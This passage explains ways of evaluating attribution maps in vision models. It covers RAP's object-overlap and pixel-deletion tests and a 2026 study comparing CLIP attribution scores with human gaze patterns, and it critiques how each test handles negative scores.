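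RAP's maps typically put positive scores on the object and negative scores on the background. Nam and colleagues compared them with hand-drawn outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. The overlap was 62.2%, compared with 58.1% for the next-best attribution method. This comparison tests whether the maps match the human expectation that a model relies on the object. If a model recognised ships by the water around them, a faithful map would put positive scores on the water and do badly on this test.

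The other test measured the model's accuracy as the 4,000 lowest-scored pixels were set to zero, 100 at a time. Accuracy hardly fell with RAP, but it fell rapidly with other methods that give negative scores. This supports the claim that RAP's negative pixels have little influence. But the comparison is uneven, because RAP's lowest scores mark weak influence, while the other methods' lowest scores mark strong opposition. Ranking the other methods' pixels by absolute score would have been fairer. A map that gave low scores to the edges of every picture might also do well, since photographers tend to put the object near the centre.

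### Agreement with human gaze

People listening to a sentence tend to look at the things they expect it to mention. On hearing "The boy will eat", they look at a cake before it is named, and they do this less on hearing "The boy will move". In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó tested whether attribution scores show the same pattern. They used the 18 pictures from the original 1999 gaze experiment and four versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They used an extension of Integrated Gradients to divide each match score among pairs of one word and one image patch.

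For each sentence, they subtracted the other objects' average score from the score of the target, such as the cake. They tested whether a verb like "eat" raised this difference before the sentence named the target.

| Treatment of the scores | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Set negative scores to zero | 4 of 4 |
| Shift all scores so that the lowest is zero | 3 of 4 |
| Softmax | 2 of 4 |
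| Leave unchanged | 0 of 4 |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task. The evidence is weaker than the gap between four models and none suggests. Adding the same amount to every object's score doesn't change the difference between the target and the others, so a shift alone should give the same results as the original scores. The shifted scores must therefore have also been rescaled, and this was enough to produce the effect in three models without discarding the negative scores. The cutoff also came with rescaling, so the cutoff itself may account for the effect in only one of the four models. The study did not test absolute values.

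Gaze depends on what people expect to hear, so agreement with it also doesn't measure how sensitive CLIP's output is to a change in the picture. If a toy train lowers the picture's match with "The boy will eat", its negative score correctly describes the model, even if nobody looks at the train. Researchers could check this by masking the train and measuring whether the match improves.
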